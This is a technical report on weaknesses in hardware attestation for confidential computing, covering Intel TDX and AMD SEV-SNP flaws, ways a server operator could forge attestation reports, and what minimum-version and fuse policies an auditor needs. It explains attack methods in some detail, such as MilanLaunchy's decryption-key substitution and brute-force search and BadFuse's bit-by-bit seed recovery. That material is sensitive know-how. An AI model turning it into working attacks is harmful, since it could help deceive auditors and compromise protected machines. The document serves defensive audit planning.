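Intel's TDX relies on an Intel-signed software module that runs on the main processor cores and manages the confidential virtual machines. It has neither AMD's secure processor nor Infinity Fabric. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed the module for Google, with access to its source code, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (2026). Intel and Google worked on the review for five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

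The review focused on features Intel added in version 1.5, especially live migration. Cloud companies use live migration to move a running virtual machine to another server, for instance so they can replace a faulty part. The TDX module used to build every virtual machine from its initial contents, but to support live migration it must also be able to create one from the encrypted state of a virtual machine on another server. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 additional lines of code in the module since version 1.0.

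They found one flaw that gave the host full control of a confidential virtual machine and four that leaked confidential memory from the module itself. The most serious flaw occurs while the module is importing a virtual machine's fixed settings. Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, explain that the host could change a virtual machine from migratable to debuggable after the module checked the setting but before the module used it. The host could then read the machine's entire decrypted state. Intel (2026) rated the advisory high severity and described the flaw as a race condition.

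Migration can happen at any point in a virtual machine's life, so the operator could wait until the auditor had accepted a correct report and then use migration to decrypt the virtual machine's state. The report was true when the chip signed it, so this is not strictly a forgery, but the result is close to that of the debugging attack on AMD. It may be worse for the auditor's connection, because the decrypted state includes the private key that the virtual machine generated for that connection, and the operator could use the key to impersonate the approved program.

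AMD's and Intel's designs shared a weakness, in that trusted code checked something that the host could still change before the result of the check took effect. With Fabricked this was a route to memory, and with TDX it was a setting in an imported virtual machine. But Swidowski and colleagues list nothing like AMD's routing problem in their summary of results, and nobody has shown that Intel chips have it.

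Intel says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities from the review in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. That finding has little bearing on an operator that attacks its own virtual machines to deceive an auditor.

### Requiring a minimum version

AMD releases the fixed firmware to server makers, who pass it on to their customers. The auditor then has to make sure that the operator has installed it, and does so by refusing reports with lower version numbers. As long as the root seed is secret, reinstalling the old firmware does not help the operator, because that firmware cannot sign with the new version's key.

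The sample report earlier was simplified to show a single firmware version, but a real AMD report gives separate numbers for the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Fabricked and BREAKFAST require different minimums, although the same firmware packages fix both. The table converts AMD's figures to decimal. The BREAKFAST minimums come from AMD's bulletin (2026) as it stood on 19 May 2026. AMD revises its bulletins, so an auditor should check the current one before copying any number into a policy.

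| Processors | First package that fixes both | Release to server makers | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BREAKFAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 3 (EPYC 7003) | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 2 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 | The same |
| Zen 4 (EPYC 8004 and 9004) | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 15 December 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 28 | Boot loader 12 |
| Zen 5 (EPYC 9005) | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 26 November 2025 | SEV-SNP firmware 5 | Operating system 2 |

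RMPocalypse was fixed earlier, and the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists TurinPI 1.0.0.6 as the first Zen 5 package with the fix. An auditor who made that package the minimum in October 2025 would have excluded servers vulnerable to RMPocalypse but still accepted servers vulnerable to Fabricked and BREAKFAST.

Version numbers do not always show whether a server has a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another flaw in the secure processor and tells verifiers to look for a particular bit in the report's platform information. On Zen 3, the fixed package leaves the boot loader's version number unchanged, so an auditor who compared only that number could not tell a repaired chip from a vulnerable one. A policy for AMD servers therefore needs to list required bits as well as minimum version numbers.

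Intel takes over more of this work. Each trusted component of a TDX machine has its own security version number. For serious flaws, Intel can also carry out a TCB recovery (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of the system that a user has to trust). After a recovery, attestation marks machines with older components as less secure. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a recovery for February 2026, the month in which Intel disclosed the migration flaw. The auditor still has to decide whether to reject a marked machine. An auditor who doesn't need live migration could also refuse any virtual machine that allows it, since TDX reports include this setting.

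### Reports from before the fix

Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only once the auditor knows to require it. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and AMD released the Zen 5 fix to server makers on 26 November. Until then, even the newest firmware was vulnerable, and no policy would have let an auditor tell a true report from a forged one. AMD did not publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026, so for four and a half months a fix existed but the public did not know what it was for.

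The operator may learn of a flaw before the auditor does. Schlüter and colleagues describe this as a persistent problem for confidential computing. Cloud companies need to hear about a flaw before their customers do so they can install the fix, but they are also the attackers the technology is meant to guard against. The researchers therefore told only AMD and let it decide whom else to tell. Even without a warning, an operator who receives new firmware can compare it with the old version to look for what changed.

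Suppose the auditor's claim about the data centre covers January to March 2026. The auditor would have read about Fabricked two weeks after the period ended. If it had kept the reports, it could sort them by version. Reports at or above the new minimum version would still count. Reports below it would no longer show that the operator had complied, though they would not prove that the operator had cheated.

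Auditors can reduce the problem by requiring operators to install the newest firmware within a fixed time of its release, say 30 days, whether or not anyone has announced a flaw. In this example, the operator would have had to install the fix by the middle of January, even though the auditor did not yet know why it mattered. However, operators would have to restart servers more often, and some would miss the deadline for innocent reasons.

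AMD's severity ratings are a poor guide to how urgent an update is for an audit. AMD rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, or medium. The scoring method rates flaws lower if they require administrator rights, because most attackers have to obtain those rights first, but a data centre's operator already has them.

### A systemic weakness or a run of bugs

Giersfeld and colleagues regard Fabricked and BREAKFAST as two examples of a "systemic attack class", in which the hypervisor breaks confidential computing by reconfiguring the network inside the chip. In its bulletins, AMD treats each flaw as a separate fault with its own fix. The difference matters to an auditor because updated servers may stay trustworthy for years if these are isolated bugs, but if the design keeps producing them, the current minimum will have to be raised again.

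Other disclosures support the researchers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29939* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw that let a privileged attacker write to the page-ownership table during setup. The entry appeared four months after AMD disclosed RMPocalypse. In June 2026, AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reported that Schlüter and Shinde had found a further flaw, in which a hypervisor could change a setting so that the secure processor read outdated data from memory while the current data was still in the main cores' caches. AMD considers this one hard to exploit because it requires precise timing. All of these flaws arise in similar ways from the secure processor's dependence on shared parts of the chip that untrusted software may configure.

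In AMD's defense, it had Zen 5 fixes ready within four months of learning about Fabricked and two months of learning about BREAKFAST. Both were firmware fixes, so nobody had to replace a processor. The evidence for a systemic problem also comes largely from one research group. Researchers have found so many flaws partly because AMD has published the source code of its Zen 4 secure processor firmware and much of its startup code, which Schlüter and colleagues say made their analysis possible. A vendor that published no code might have just as many flaws, with fewer of them discovered.

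On balance, the researchers have the better case on AMD. AMD's bulletins on Fabricked and BREAKFAST describe missing locks and missing checks for locks. They do not mention any change to the two behaviors that made the attacks possible: the network applies device routes to the secure processor's memory requests, and the secure processor uses its highest rank even for routine work on behalf of the host. Giersfeld and colleagues think that lowering the rank may require new hardware. They also warn that locks must cover every control unit on the chip, including any missing from public documents. The fixes probably stop the published attacks, but an attacker who finds another unlocked setting could mount a similar attack.

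The evidence does not show that the claim holds for other manufacturers. Both ETH Zurich teams wanted to examine Intel's chips but gave up because Intel does not document how the chips route memory requests. Swidowski and colleagues could not review the Intel code that checks a server's configuration at startup because they did not have access to it. An earlier Google study considered malicious boot firmware on TDX and found no weakness, though its researchers complained about the lack of source code and specifications. Arm's equivalent technology was not yet on sale in a form the researchers could test.

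Intel's record shows why a clean review offers limited reassurance. Microsoft's security researchers had already spent four months reviewing TDX 1.5, including live migration, and examined 29 lines of attack, according to the report Intel published. Google's team still found a flaw in live migration that gave the host full control. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed more vulnerabilities in the TDX module and again rated the advisory high.

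Between October 2025 and June 2026, AMD's customers learned of five flaws that let a host undermine SEV-SNP's memory protection: RMPocalypse, the similar flaw in setup, Fabricked, BREAKFAST and the problem with outdated data. An auditor relying on these chips should expect to raise the minimum version several times a year, and should keep every report to reassess the old ones each time.

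## Forging reports with software alone and minutes of computing

The attacks on the launch record still needed a genuine AMD chip to sign the false report. An operator who has copied the endorsement key can sign false reports without the chip. To copy the key, the operator first has to run its own code on the secure processor, which handles the key and is meant to run only firmware that AMD has signed.

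Researchers stole AMD's keys in 2019, and AMD later redesigned them so that a theft would do less damage. In 2026 Shen and Qin ran their own code on the secure processor of EPYC Milan, using only software and a few minutes of computing. This first step alone lets an attacker forge only reports that show an old version number. An auditor is protected if their policy checks the right version number, but some plausible policies don't check it.

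### One key for the life of the chip

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) examined EPYC Naples, the first AMD server processors that could encrypt virtual machines, which predated SEV-SNP. Each Naples chip computed a single endorsement key from a secret in its fuses. The computation did not use the firmware version, so the key stayed the same through every update.

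The secure processor first runs the boot ROM, which AMD builds into the chip and cannot change afterwards. The boot ROM loads a larger program, the boot loader, from a flash memory chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. The boot loader then loads and checks the firmware that manages protected virtual machines. Some versions of the boot loader checked signatures incorrectly, which let Buhren and colleagues load a modified copy of that firmware. The modified firmware could read the secure processor's private memory, and they used it to copy the endorsement keys of three EPYC chips. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with a stolen key. Anyone can verify the signature with the certificate that AMD issued for the chip.

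AMD had already fixed the faulty check by then, but the fix did not help because the boot ROM accepted any boot loader with a valid signature, however old. The owner of a fully updated server could install a faulty version, copy the key and then reinstall the update. On many motherboards, the owner could do this without opening the case, because the ordinary update tool would install the old version.

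AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could change a fuse setting to make chips reject everything signed with the old firmware-signing key. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. The change would not have been enough, because a stolen endorsement key would have stayed valid. Customers could set a minimum version for the firmware interface, but the firmware itself enforced that minimum, so a modified copy could report any version.

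With the key from a single chip, a cloud company could rent out ordinary servers, with no memory encryption, as if they were protected. Buhren and colleagues suggest that a company might do this to save memory. A hypervisor that can read customers' memory can store identical pages only once, which lets the company fit more customers on each server. Encryption prevents this, so a company that faked it could keep the savings and still charge extra for the protection. The stolen key also let a dishonest administrator pose as the destination of a migrating virtual machine and decrypt that machine, even if its original server had no flaw.

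The researchers concluded that no software update could repair Naples. They reported the stolen keys to AMD so that it could revoke the keys' certificates. But AMD can only do this for keys it knows were stolen, and an operator that steals a key to deceive an auditor won't report the theft.

### Keys tied to the firmware version

Buhren and colleagues assumed that firmware would keep having bugs, so they proposed a design that could recover from one. The chip would compute its endorsement key partly from its firmware version. Each security update would then give the chip a new key, and a key stolen through an old version could not sign for a newer version.

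SEV-SNP works on the same principle. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the details on a Milan chip after taking control of its secure processor by briefly disturbing the voltage. AMD uses a hash chain, a series of secrets in which each one is the hash of the one before. Computing a hash is easy, but finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible. With only four firmware versions, the chain would look like this:

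secret 4 = root seed

secret 3 = Hash(secret 4)

secret 2 = Hash(secret 3)

secret 1 = Hash(secret 2)

When the chip starts version 2, the boot ROM reads the root seed, hashes it twice and passes on secret 2. It then blocks access to the seed until the next restart. The endorsement key comes from the secret that the boot ROM passed on. An attacker who controls one of the versions can therefore sign for the following:

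| Version the attacker controls | Secret it receives | Versions it can sign for | An auditor who requires version 3 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret 1 | 1 | Refuses every forgery |
| 2 | Secret 2 | 1 and 2 | Refuses every forgery |
| 3 | Secret 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | Accepts a forgery for version 3 |
| 4 | Secret 4 | All four | Accepts forgeries for versions 3 and 4 |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw and version 3 fixes it. The operator reinstalls version 2, exploits the flaw and gets secret 2. Hashing secret 2 gives it secret 1. It cannot get secret 3, because that would require finding the input that hashes to secret 2. Once the auditor raises its minimum to version 3, the stolen key is useless. On Naples, all four versions would have shared one key, so the stolen key would have stayed useful permanently.

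AMD's real chain has 256 versions, numbered 0 to 255. To reach version 24, the chip hashes its starting secret 255 − 24 = 231 times. AMD wanted newer secrets to yield older ones because SEV-SNP lets a host report an older version than the one installed, and the firmware needs the older version's key to sign that report. But a flaw in the newest firmware also exposes the keys for all earlier versions, though this doesn't affect an auditor who refuses those versions.

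AMD has to certify all these keys. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), its server creates a certificate whenever someone asks for one, for a particular chip and a particular combination of component versions. For a Milan chip the request can contain three numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255:

128 × 128 × 128 × 256 = 536,870,912 combinations

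AMD probably keeps a copy of each chip's secret and computes the public keys on demand, since it is very unlikely to have computed half a billion of them in advance for every chip it sold. AMD says the service runs on hardware security modules, devices built to guard keys. If AMD keeps the secrets in those modules, anyone who could make the modules release the secrets or sign with them could forge reports for any chip without touching it.

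### A signature on the encrypted firmware

AMD (2021) disclosed the flaw behind MilanLaunchy in a list of vulnerabilities in November 2021. It wrote that a ROM in the processor "improperly implements decryption of signed off-chip firmware", and that an attacker might exploit this to compromise the authenticity of attestation. AMD credited a Microsoft researcher with reporting the flaw, rated its severity medium and gave no technical details.

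More than four years later, Shen and Qin searched AMD's old bulletins for a way into Milan's secure processor. Nobody had published a software-only method. They reverse-engineered the startup process, found the flaw that the 2021 entry referred to and turned it into a working attack called MilanLaunchy.

AMD encrypted the first boot loaders for Milan, so the boot ROM had to decrypt the boot loader as well as check its signature. AMD's signature covered the encrypted file, so a valid signature proved that the encrypted bytes came from AMD. But the code that the processor runs also depends on the decryption key, which the signature did not cover.

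Suppose the encrypted boot loader is the number 7, and decrypting means subtracting the key. With AMD's key, 3, the processor gets 4 and runs that. If an attacker replaces the key with 5, the processor gets 2 and runs that instead. AMD's signature on the 7 is valid both times because the 7 hasn't changed.

Real encryption is far more complicated than subtraction, but it has the same weakness here. The decryption key was stored in encrypted form in the flash memory alongside the boot loader, where the operator could overwrite it. Milan's boot ROM did check this key by verifying a tag. But making a valid tag requires the same secret as checking one, and every Milan chip contains that secret. Anyone who extracts it from one chip, by any means, can make valid tags for all of them.

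Shen and Qin compared Milan with the generations before and after it:

| Generation | What AMD's signature covers | What happens if an attacker changes the decryption key |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | A header and the decrypted code | The code comes out different, so the signature fails |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | A header and the encrypted code | The signature is still valid, and the processor runs the changed code |
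| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | A header and the encrypted code, with a hash of the decrypted code in the header | The code no longer matches the hash, so the processor rejects it |

The oldest of these designs did not have this flaw, so AMD introduced it when changing what the signature covered. The later chips fixed it with one extra comparison.

### The cost of 32 bits

Decrypting firmware with the wrong key normally produces gibberish. The attacker can't work backwards from the code they want to a key that would produce it, so they have to try keys one after another and check each result. Each bit that has to be right halves the chance of success, so getting the first *n* bits right takes about 2ⁿ trials on average.

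An instruction for the secure processor is 32 bits long. Suppose a computer can try 20 million keys a second:

2³² = 4,294,967,296 trials

4,294,967,296 ÷ 20,000,000 per second ≈ 215 seconds, or about 3.6 minutes

Fixing two instructions in a row would take 64 bits:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 20,000,000 per second ≈ 9.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 29,000 years

The speed is an assumption, but the result agrees with Shen and Qin's report that their search took a few minutes on average. Search times vary by chance, and at this speed about one search in twenty would take longer than 11 minutes. Even ten thousand such computers would need almost three years to fix 64 bits.

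The attacker needs only one instruction. It can make the processor jump to code elsewhere in its memory, so the gibberish that follows never runs. This was useful on Milan because the boot ROM did not erase data that it had loaded and then rejected. An attacker could therefore leave a whole unsigned program in memory and use the one instruction to jump to it.

The few minutes do not include the time the first attacker needs to extract the secret that all Milan chips share and to do the reverse engineering that comes before the search. AMD distributed the same encrypted boot loader to everyone, so a key that works on one Milan server should work on the others. Shen and Qin have also published the source code of their attack, which leaves later attackers less to work out.

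The attack also requires full control of the host's software and a way to rewrite the motherboard's flash memory, and the operator in the data centre example already has both. Shen and Qin used an EPYC 7413 on a Tyan motherboard. They rewrote the flash through the board's management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators maintain a server remotely, so they did not have to open the case. Their modified boot loader did everything the normal one does, so the server still started Linux as usual.

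### What the forger can sign

Running code on the secure processor does not automatically give the attacker the current endorsement key. The boot ROM derives the secret before it hands over control, using the version number in the boot loader's signed header, which the attacker can't change. Starting with a firmware package called MilanPI 1.0.0.3, AMD stopped encrypting the boot loader and raised its version number. The attack needs an encrypted boot loader, so the attacker has to reinstall one with the lowest version number and receives the secret for that version, which is the first row of the four-version table. The attacker can therefore sign reports only as a server that nobody has updated since 2021. Shen and Qin call AMD's defence effective from a cryptographic perspective.

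Unlike in the four-version example, the real keys come from several hash chains run one after another, one for each component version number in a Milan report. The first chain starts from the root seed and stops at the boot loader's version. Its result is the starting point of the next chain, and so on down to the processor's microcode. An attacker who has the secret for an old boot loader can therefore compute all the later chains from the start and choose any version for the other components.

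Buhren and Krachenfels noticed this and gave an example of a valid key that combines an outdated component with version 255, the highest possible, for both the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. They don't consider it a vulnerability because the report still shows the outdated component, which has more privileges than the components with inflated version numbers. This reasoning assumes that the verifier checks every version number.

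AMD's minimum against Fabricked on Milan is SEV-SNP firmware 29 with a mitigation bit set, and an auditor might copy only those two requirements into its policy. An operator using MilanLaunchy could then compute a key for the lowest boot loader version and SEV-SNP firmware 29. With that key, the operator could fill in every field of the forged report, including the mitigation bit. AMD lists no rule against issuing a certificate for such a mixture of old and new versions, so the signature should verify. This is an inference from the published design of the keys, and Shen and Qin do not describe such an attack on a verifier. But the precaution has no drawback, so a policy for Milan servers should set a minimum for the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, and refuse a report that fails any of them.

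If an auditor has an inventory of chips, forging reports takes more work, because each chip has its own root seed and the operator has to extract the seed from every chip it wants to impersonate. With a software attack, though, each extraction means rewriting the flash and restarting, which the operator can do remotely for every chip in a building.

### Whether AMD fixed the flaw in 2021

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD published its response on 12 May. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), MilanLaunchy is "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. But Shen and Qin write that the underlying vulnerability "remains permanently exploitable". AMD can't change the boot ROM in chips it has already sold, and nothing in Milan prevents the owner from reinstalling an old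 boot loader.

AMD is right about servers that run the newer firmware, but the researchers are right when the owner chooses the firmware. The operator owns the server in the data centre example, so the attack will work there for the life of the chips. AMD's fix still helps auditors because it makes the forged reports recognisable, but it does not help those who accept any genuine AMD signature.

The two statements also differ in what they imply for people who never check a report. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could plant code on an EPYC server before delivery, and that a buyer who doesn't use SEV-SNP would have no attestation report to reveal the old firmware. Some of AMD's workstation processors, the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX series, have the same boot ROM and no version-bound keys. AMD asked the researchers to delay publication from February to May because of these processors.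 It lists no corrected firmware for them and recommends protecting the flash memory from unauthorised changes. An owner who suspects tampering can rewrite the flash by hand with official firmware.

AMD's 2021 bulletin lists MilanPI 1.0.0.4, released in June 2021, as the fix, while its 2026 statement lists 1.0.0.3. The bulletin covers many flaws, so 1.0.0.4 may have been the first package that fixed all of them. The discrepancy makes no practical difference to an auditor who already requires the later fixes for Fabricked and BREAKFAST.

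The version limit holds only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin used MilanLaunchy as the first step of a second attack, BadFuse, which extracts the seed.

### EntrySign and the ÆPIC leak

In February 2025, AMD disclosed EntrySign, another flaw in how its chips check signatures. It affects microcode, the low-level code inside the main processor cores that determines what each machine instruction does. AMD fixes processor errors by sending out signed microcode patches. The processor computes a short fingerprint of each patch and uses it to check the signature. Google's researchers, quoted by Openwall (2025), traced the flaw to CMAC, the function AMD used to compute the fingerprint.

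CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key check whether anyone has altered their messages. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different message with the same fingerprint, so CMAC can't replace a hash function unless the key stays secret. TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key published by NIST, the US standards institute, since the first Zen processors. The researchers could therefore write their own patches and get the processor to accept them. *EntrySign*, by two of the researchers (Nspace and spq, 2025), says that this works on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5.

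In both EntrySign and MilanLaunchy, AMD's signature covered something related to the code, and an attacker could change the code without changing what was signed. But a forged EntrySign patch does not by itself expose the signing key, because microcode runs on the main cores and the key is in the secure processor. Instead, the patch undermines a true report. The chip can start exactly the approved program and measure it correctly, but the program's instructions may no longer do what its programmers intended.

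In a demonstration, Google changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. The virtual machine needs random numbers to generate the private key for the auditor's connection. If the software relied on this instruction alone, the operator could work out the key and impersonate the approved program.

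The attacker needs administrator rights, which the operator has. AMD rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 (high) and says that a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. The fix requires at least SEV-SNP firmware version 24 on Milan and 23 on Zen 4, so an auditor who requires the fixes for Fabricked will also exclude servers vulnerable to this flaw. The operator has to install new boot firmware as well as the microcode patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that updates through the operating system alone can't fully resolve the problem.

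Software has exposed signing keys on Intel chips too. Academic researchers published the ÆPIC leak, a flaw in some Intel processors, in 2022. When software with administrator rights read certain registers of the interrupt controller, the part of the chip that signals the cores when a device needs attention, the processor returned leftover data, including data from SGX enclaves. The researchers recovered SGX attestation keys from this data within seconds, without having to get unauthorised code past a signature check. An attacker with such a key can sign false reports, as the 2019 attacker could on AMD. Intel fixed the flaw with a microcode update, so verifiers again had to refuse machines that lacked it.

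### AMD's August 2026 bulletin

AMD's 11 August 2026 bulletin on the secure processor also credits Muyan Shen, but it doesn't concern MilanLaunchy. AMD released most of the fixes in November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy. The bulletin also covers Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which reject firmware decrypted with the wrong key. These newer generations therefore had a different weakness that could let an attacker run code on the secure processor, so an auditor can't avoid the problem simply by refusing Milan chips.

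AMD says the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model because it requires physical access, and describes the fixes as an additional layer of defence. The data centre operator has physical access, so the auditor should require the fixes.

That is harder on Milan, where repaired and unrepaired boot loaders have the same version number and only bit 5 of the report's platform information distinguishes them. The boot ROM therefore gives both boot loaders the same secret. If an attacker can use the flaw to read that secret on an unrepaired server, they can set bit 5 themselves and sign the report as a repaired server would. AMD does not say whether the flaw exposes the secret. Until AMD raises the version number, an auditor should treat bit 5 on a Milan server as an unverified claim by the operator, because no key tied to the boot loader's version backs it.

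## What hardware fuses fix and where they have failed

The attacks on AMD's keys in 2019 and 2026 both began with the owner reinstalling old firmware. AMD had replaced that firmware but could not revoke its signature, and an owner can write anything to a motherboard's flash memory. Fuses are the usual proposal for preventing such reinstallation. A fuse starts as an intact conductor inside the chip, representing a 0. A strong pulse of current burns it out, permanently changing the 0 to a 1.

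Locks that depend on firmware are easier to undo than blown fuses. *AMD SEV Firmware Downgrade via Lock Bit Modification* (stack.watch, 2026) reports that AMD's SEV firmware failed to protect one of its lock bits, so a privileged attacker could change the bit and return the server to older firmware. A blown fuse, which stores a one, can't be reset this way. But anyone who can send the pulse that blows fuses can still change a zero to a one by blowing an intact fuse. This weakness exposed the root seed on AMD's Milan processors.

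### Four uses of fuses

Policy proposals tend to mention fuses as if they did one thing. Chip designers use them for at least four, and each stops something different:

| Use | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the root seed | Signing reports on a computer without the chip's secret | A chip that signs a false report, or a theft of the seed |
| Recording a minimum firmware version | Using old firmware to steal a key or falsify a measurement | Flaws in firmware at or above the minimum |
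| Revoking a firmware-signing key | Running anything signed with that key | Flaws in firmware signed with the remaining keys |
| Fixing a limit or licence check in silicon | Forbidden work, whatever the chip's reports claim | False reports about which software runs |

The root seed has to be stored where the chip's owner can't copy it. If AMD kept it in flash memory, any owner could read it and sign reports on a laptop. Fuses let AMD put a different seed in each chip at the factory, and the boot ROM can then hide it from all later software.

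An auditor can refuse reports that show old firmware, but a chip still needs a minimum-version fuse if old firmware can reach a secret that never expires, as it could with the endorsement key on Naples. The fuse also protects machines whose reports nobody checks, such as the Threadripper workstations that share Milan's boot ROM.

Revoking a signing key is a blunter measure because the boot ROM then rejects everything signed with that key, including good firmware. The manufacturer therefore first has to sign its current firmware with a new key. Revocation is the right response if someone steals the firmware-signing key, because a thief can put any version number on the firmware they sign. Shen and Qin found fuses on Milan for revoking three public keys, with three fuses for each revocation so that one faulty fuse doesn't decide the result. Revoking an endorsement key's certificate, by contrast,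 has an effect only if the auditor checks AMD's list.

A limit or licence check lets a regulator enforce part of a rule without relying on the chip's reports, though it doesn't make those reports more accurate. The fuses can store a number or a key, but the chip also needs a circuit that blocks operation when the check fails.

### How a minimum version would have protected Milan

*Firmware anti-rollback* (Nadarajah and Chien, 2022), a patent assigned to AMD's graphics subsidiary, ATI Technologies, describes a way to block outdated firmware. The security processor starts from its built-in ROM and reads a minimum security level from one-time fuses. It compares this minimum with the security level of a table in flash memory. The table lists the oldest acceptable version of each firmware module. If the table's level is below the minimum, the check fails. Otherwise, the processor uses the table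 to check the boot loader, and the boot loader checks the remaining modules. To rule out an old version, the manufacturer issues a new table and blows more fuses to raise the minimum.

The table saves fuses, which the patent says are in short supply. The simplest way to count with fuses is to treat them as tally marks and blow one more each time the minimum rises. Suppose a server has four firmware components, each needing three increases a year for eight years:

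4 components × 3 increases × 8 years = 96 fuses

If one fuse counter covers a table with all four minimums, and the manufacturer issues three new tables a year, it needs only

3 increases × 8 years = 24 fuses

Applied to Milan, a minimum-version fuse would have interrupted MilanLaunchy, the attack that runs unsigned code on the secure processor, at an early step. In this simplified example, the vulnerable boot loader is version 1 and its replacement is version 2:

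| Step | Milan as sold | Milan with a fused minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator writes boot loader 1 to flash | This works | This works, since the fuse doesn't protect the flash |
| The boot ROM checks AMD's signature | Valid | Valid |
| The boot ROM compares the version with the fuses | It has no such check | 1 is less than 2, so it refuses the boot loader |
| The boot ROM decrypts the boot loader with the operator's altered key | The operator's code runs | The attack never gets this far |

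The operator can't change the 1 to a 2, because the version number is in the signed header.

The boot ROM has to make this comparison itself, because an operator who replaces the boot loader also removes any check inside it. The boot ROM also has to check the recovery copy, which it tries when the main copy fails. MilanLaunchy used a recovery copy with a valid signature, so a check on the main copy alone would not have stopped it.

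When the fuse is blown matters just as much. Suppose AMD had shipped the check and told owners in 2021 to install an update that raised the minimum to 2. A dishonest operator could have postponed the update, extracted the root seed and then blown the fuse. Its server would look fully protected, but the operator would still have the seed. A minimum-version fuse is therefore most reliable against flaws the manufacturer knows about before delivery. For later flaws, an auditor would need to know that the fuse was blown before the operator could exploit them, and a report signed with a stolen seed can't prove that.

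Milan's boot ROM has no version check for the boot loader, and AMD can't add one to finished chips. If the key-revocation fuses work as their labels suggest, AMD could instead sign Milan's current firmware with a new key and revoke the old one, which would block the vulnerable boot loaders. This is an inference from the fuse map, and Shen and Qin did not test it. Revoking the key would also not protect any chip whose owner has already extracted the seed.

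### Which processors enforce a minimum version

Some AMD processors can enforce a minimum version, but the protection may be off. Documentation in the Linux kernel, which lists an AMD employee as its contact, describes a status file that reads 1 if the secure processor is enforcing rollback protection and 0 if it is not. A separate file shows whether the chip has been "fused to prevent tampering". The documentation does not list the models that support these settings. Administrators can use the files to check their own company's computers, but an auditor cannot rely on them because the operator controls the copy of Linux that displays them.

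The evidence on AMD's server chips is discouraging. *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026), from the server maker Supermicro, says that someone could re-expose a secure-processor flaw, which AMD disclosed that month, by returning the firmware to a version from before a 2024 security patch. The warning covers Supermicro's H12, H13 and H14 boards, and AMD lists affected processors from Milan to Zen 5. This rollback would not work if fuses in those processors already blocked the older firmware. AMD's bulletin doesn't say whether the fixed packages prevent a return to it.

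Intel (2026) tells computer manufacturers to finish its end-of-manufacturing process and enable a feature called Firmware Version Control. It also recommends CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that customers can use to check how their firmware is configured. Intel does not say in its announcement whether the feature stores the minimum firmware version in fuses or which server models enable it by default.

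For each Nvidia GPU model, an auditor should ask Nvidia to state in writing where the chip stores the minimum version, what that version is now, who can raise it and whether the chip's permanent code enforces it. A general claim of "rollback protection" is not enough.

The auditor can also test the answer by picking a server at random and trying to start it with firmware that the manufacturer signed but has since withdrawn. If the server starts, the chip is not blocking that version. The operator should agree to the test beforehand, since old firmware may fail for ordinary reasons and someone will have to restore the server afterwards.

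### BadFuse and the seed that software could change

Each time Milan starts, its boot ROM copies the root seed from the fuses and closes a latch that blocks further reads until the chip is powered off. Shen and Qin tried to read the fuses after the latch had closed and got only zeros.

The latch does not control the part of the chip that blows fuses. The boot loader needs access to this part because AMD lets server makers lock a processor to their own boot firmware by blowing fuses. Shen and Qin found that, with factory settings, the boot loader could also blow the fuses that hold the seed. They could not tell whether AMD had left out write protection or included it but left it switched off.

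An attacker using BadFuse must first run their own code on the secure processor, which MilanLaunchy makes possible. Shen and Qin then give two independent ways to get the seed.

One attack replaces the key that the chip trusts. The boot ROM normally accepts firmware only if its signature traces back to AMD's public key, whose hash is built into the ROM. But Milan has undocumented fuses for the hash of a different public key. If these fuses are not all zeros, the boot ROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. An attacker can write the hash of their own key there and sign firmware with any version number, up to the maximum of 255.

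Version 255 is at the top of the hash chain, where the chip hasn't yet hashed the root seed, so an attacker who has that version's secret can compute the secrets for all lower versions.

The other way is to work out the seed one bit at a time. The attacker blows one of the seed's fuses, restarts the server and looks at the endorsement key that the chip derives. If the bit was 0, it is now 1, so the chip has a different seed and a different endorsement key. If the bit was already 1, nothing changes. Shen and Qin found that sending the pulse to a blown fuse does no damage. With a four-bit seed of 0110, the attack would go like this:

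| Fuse the attacker blows | Seed in the chip afterwards | Does the endorsement key change? | Original bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1110 | Yes | 0 |
| Second | 1110 | No | 1 |
| Third | 1110 | No | 1 |
| Fourth | 1111 | Yes | 0 |

The attacker recovers the original seed, shown in the last column, without reading a fuse. The hash functions don't prevent this, because the attacker only has to notice that the key changed, not reverse the hashes.

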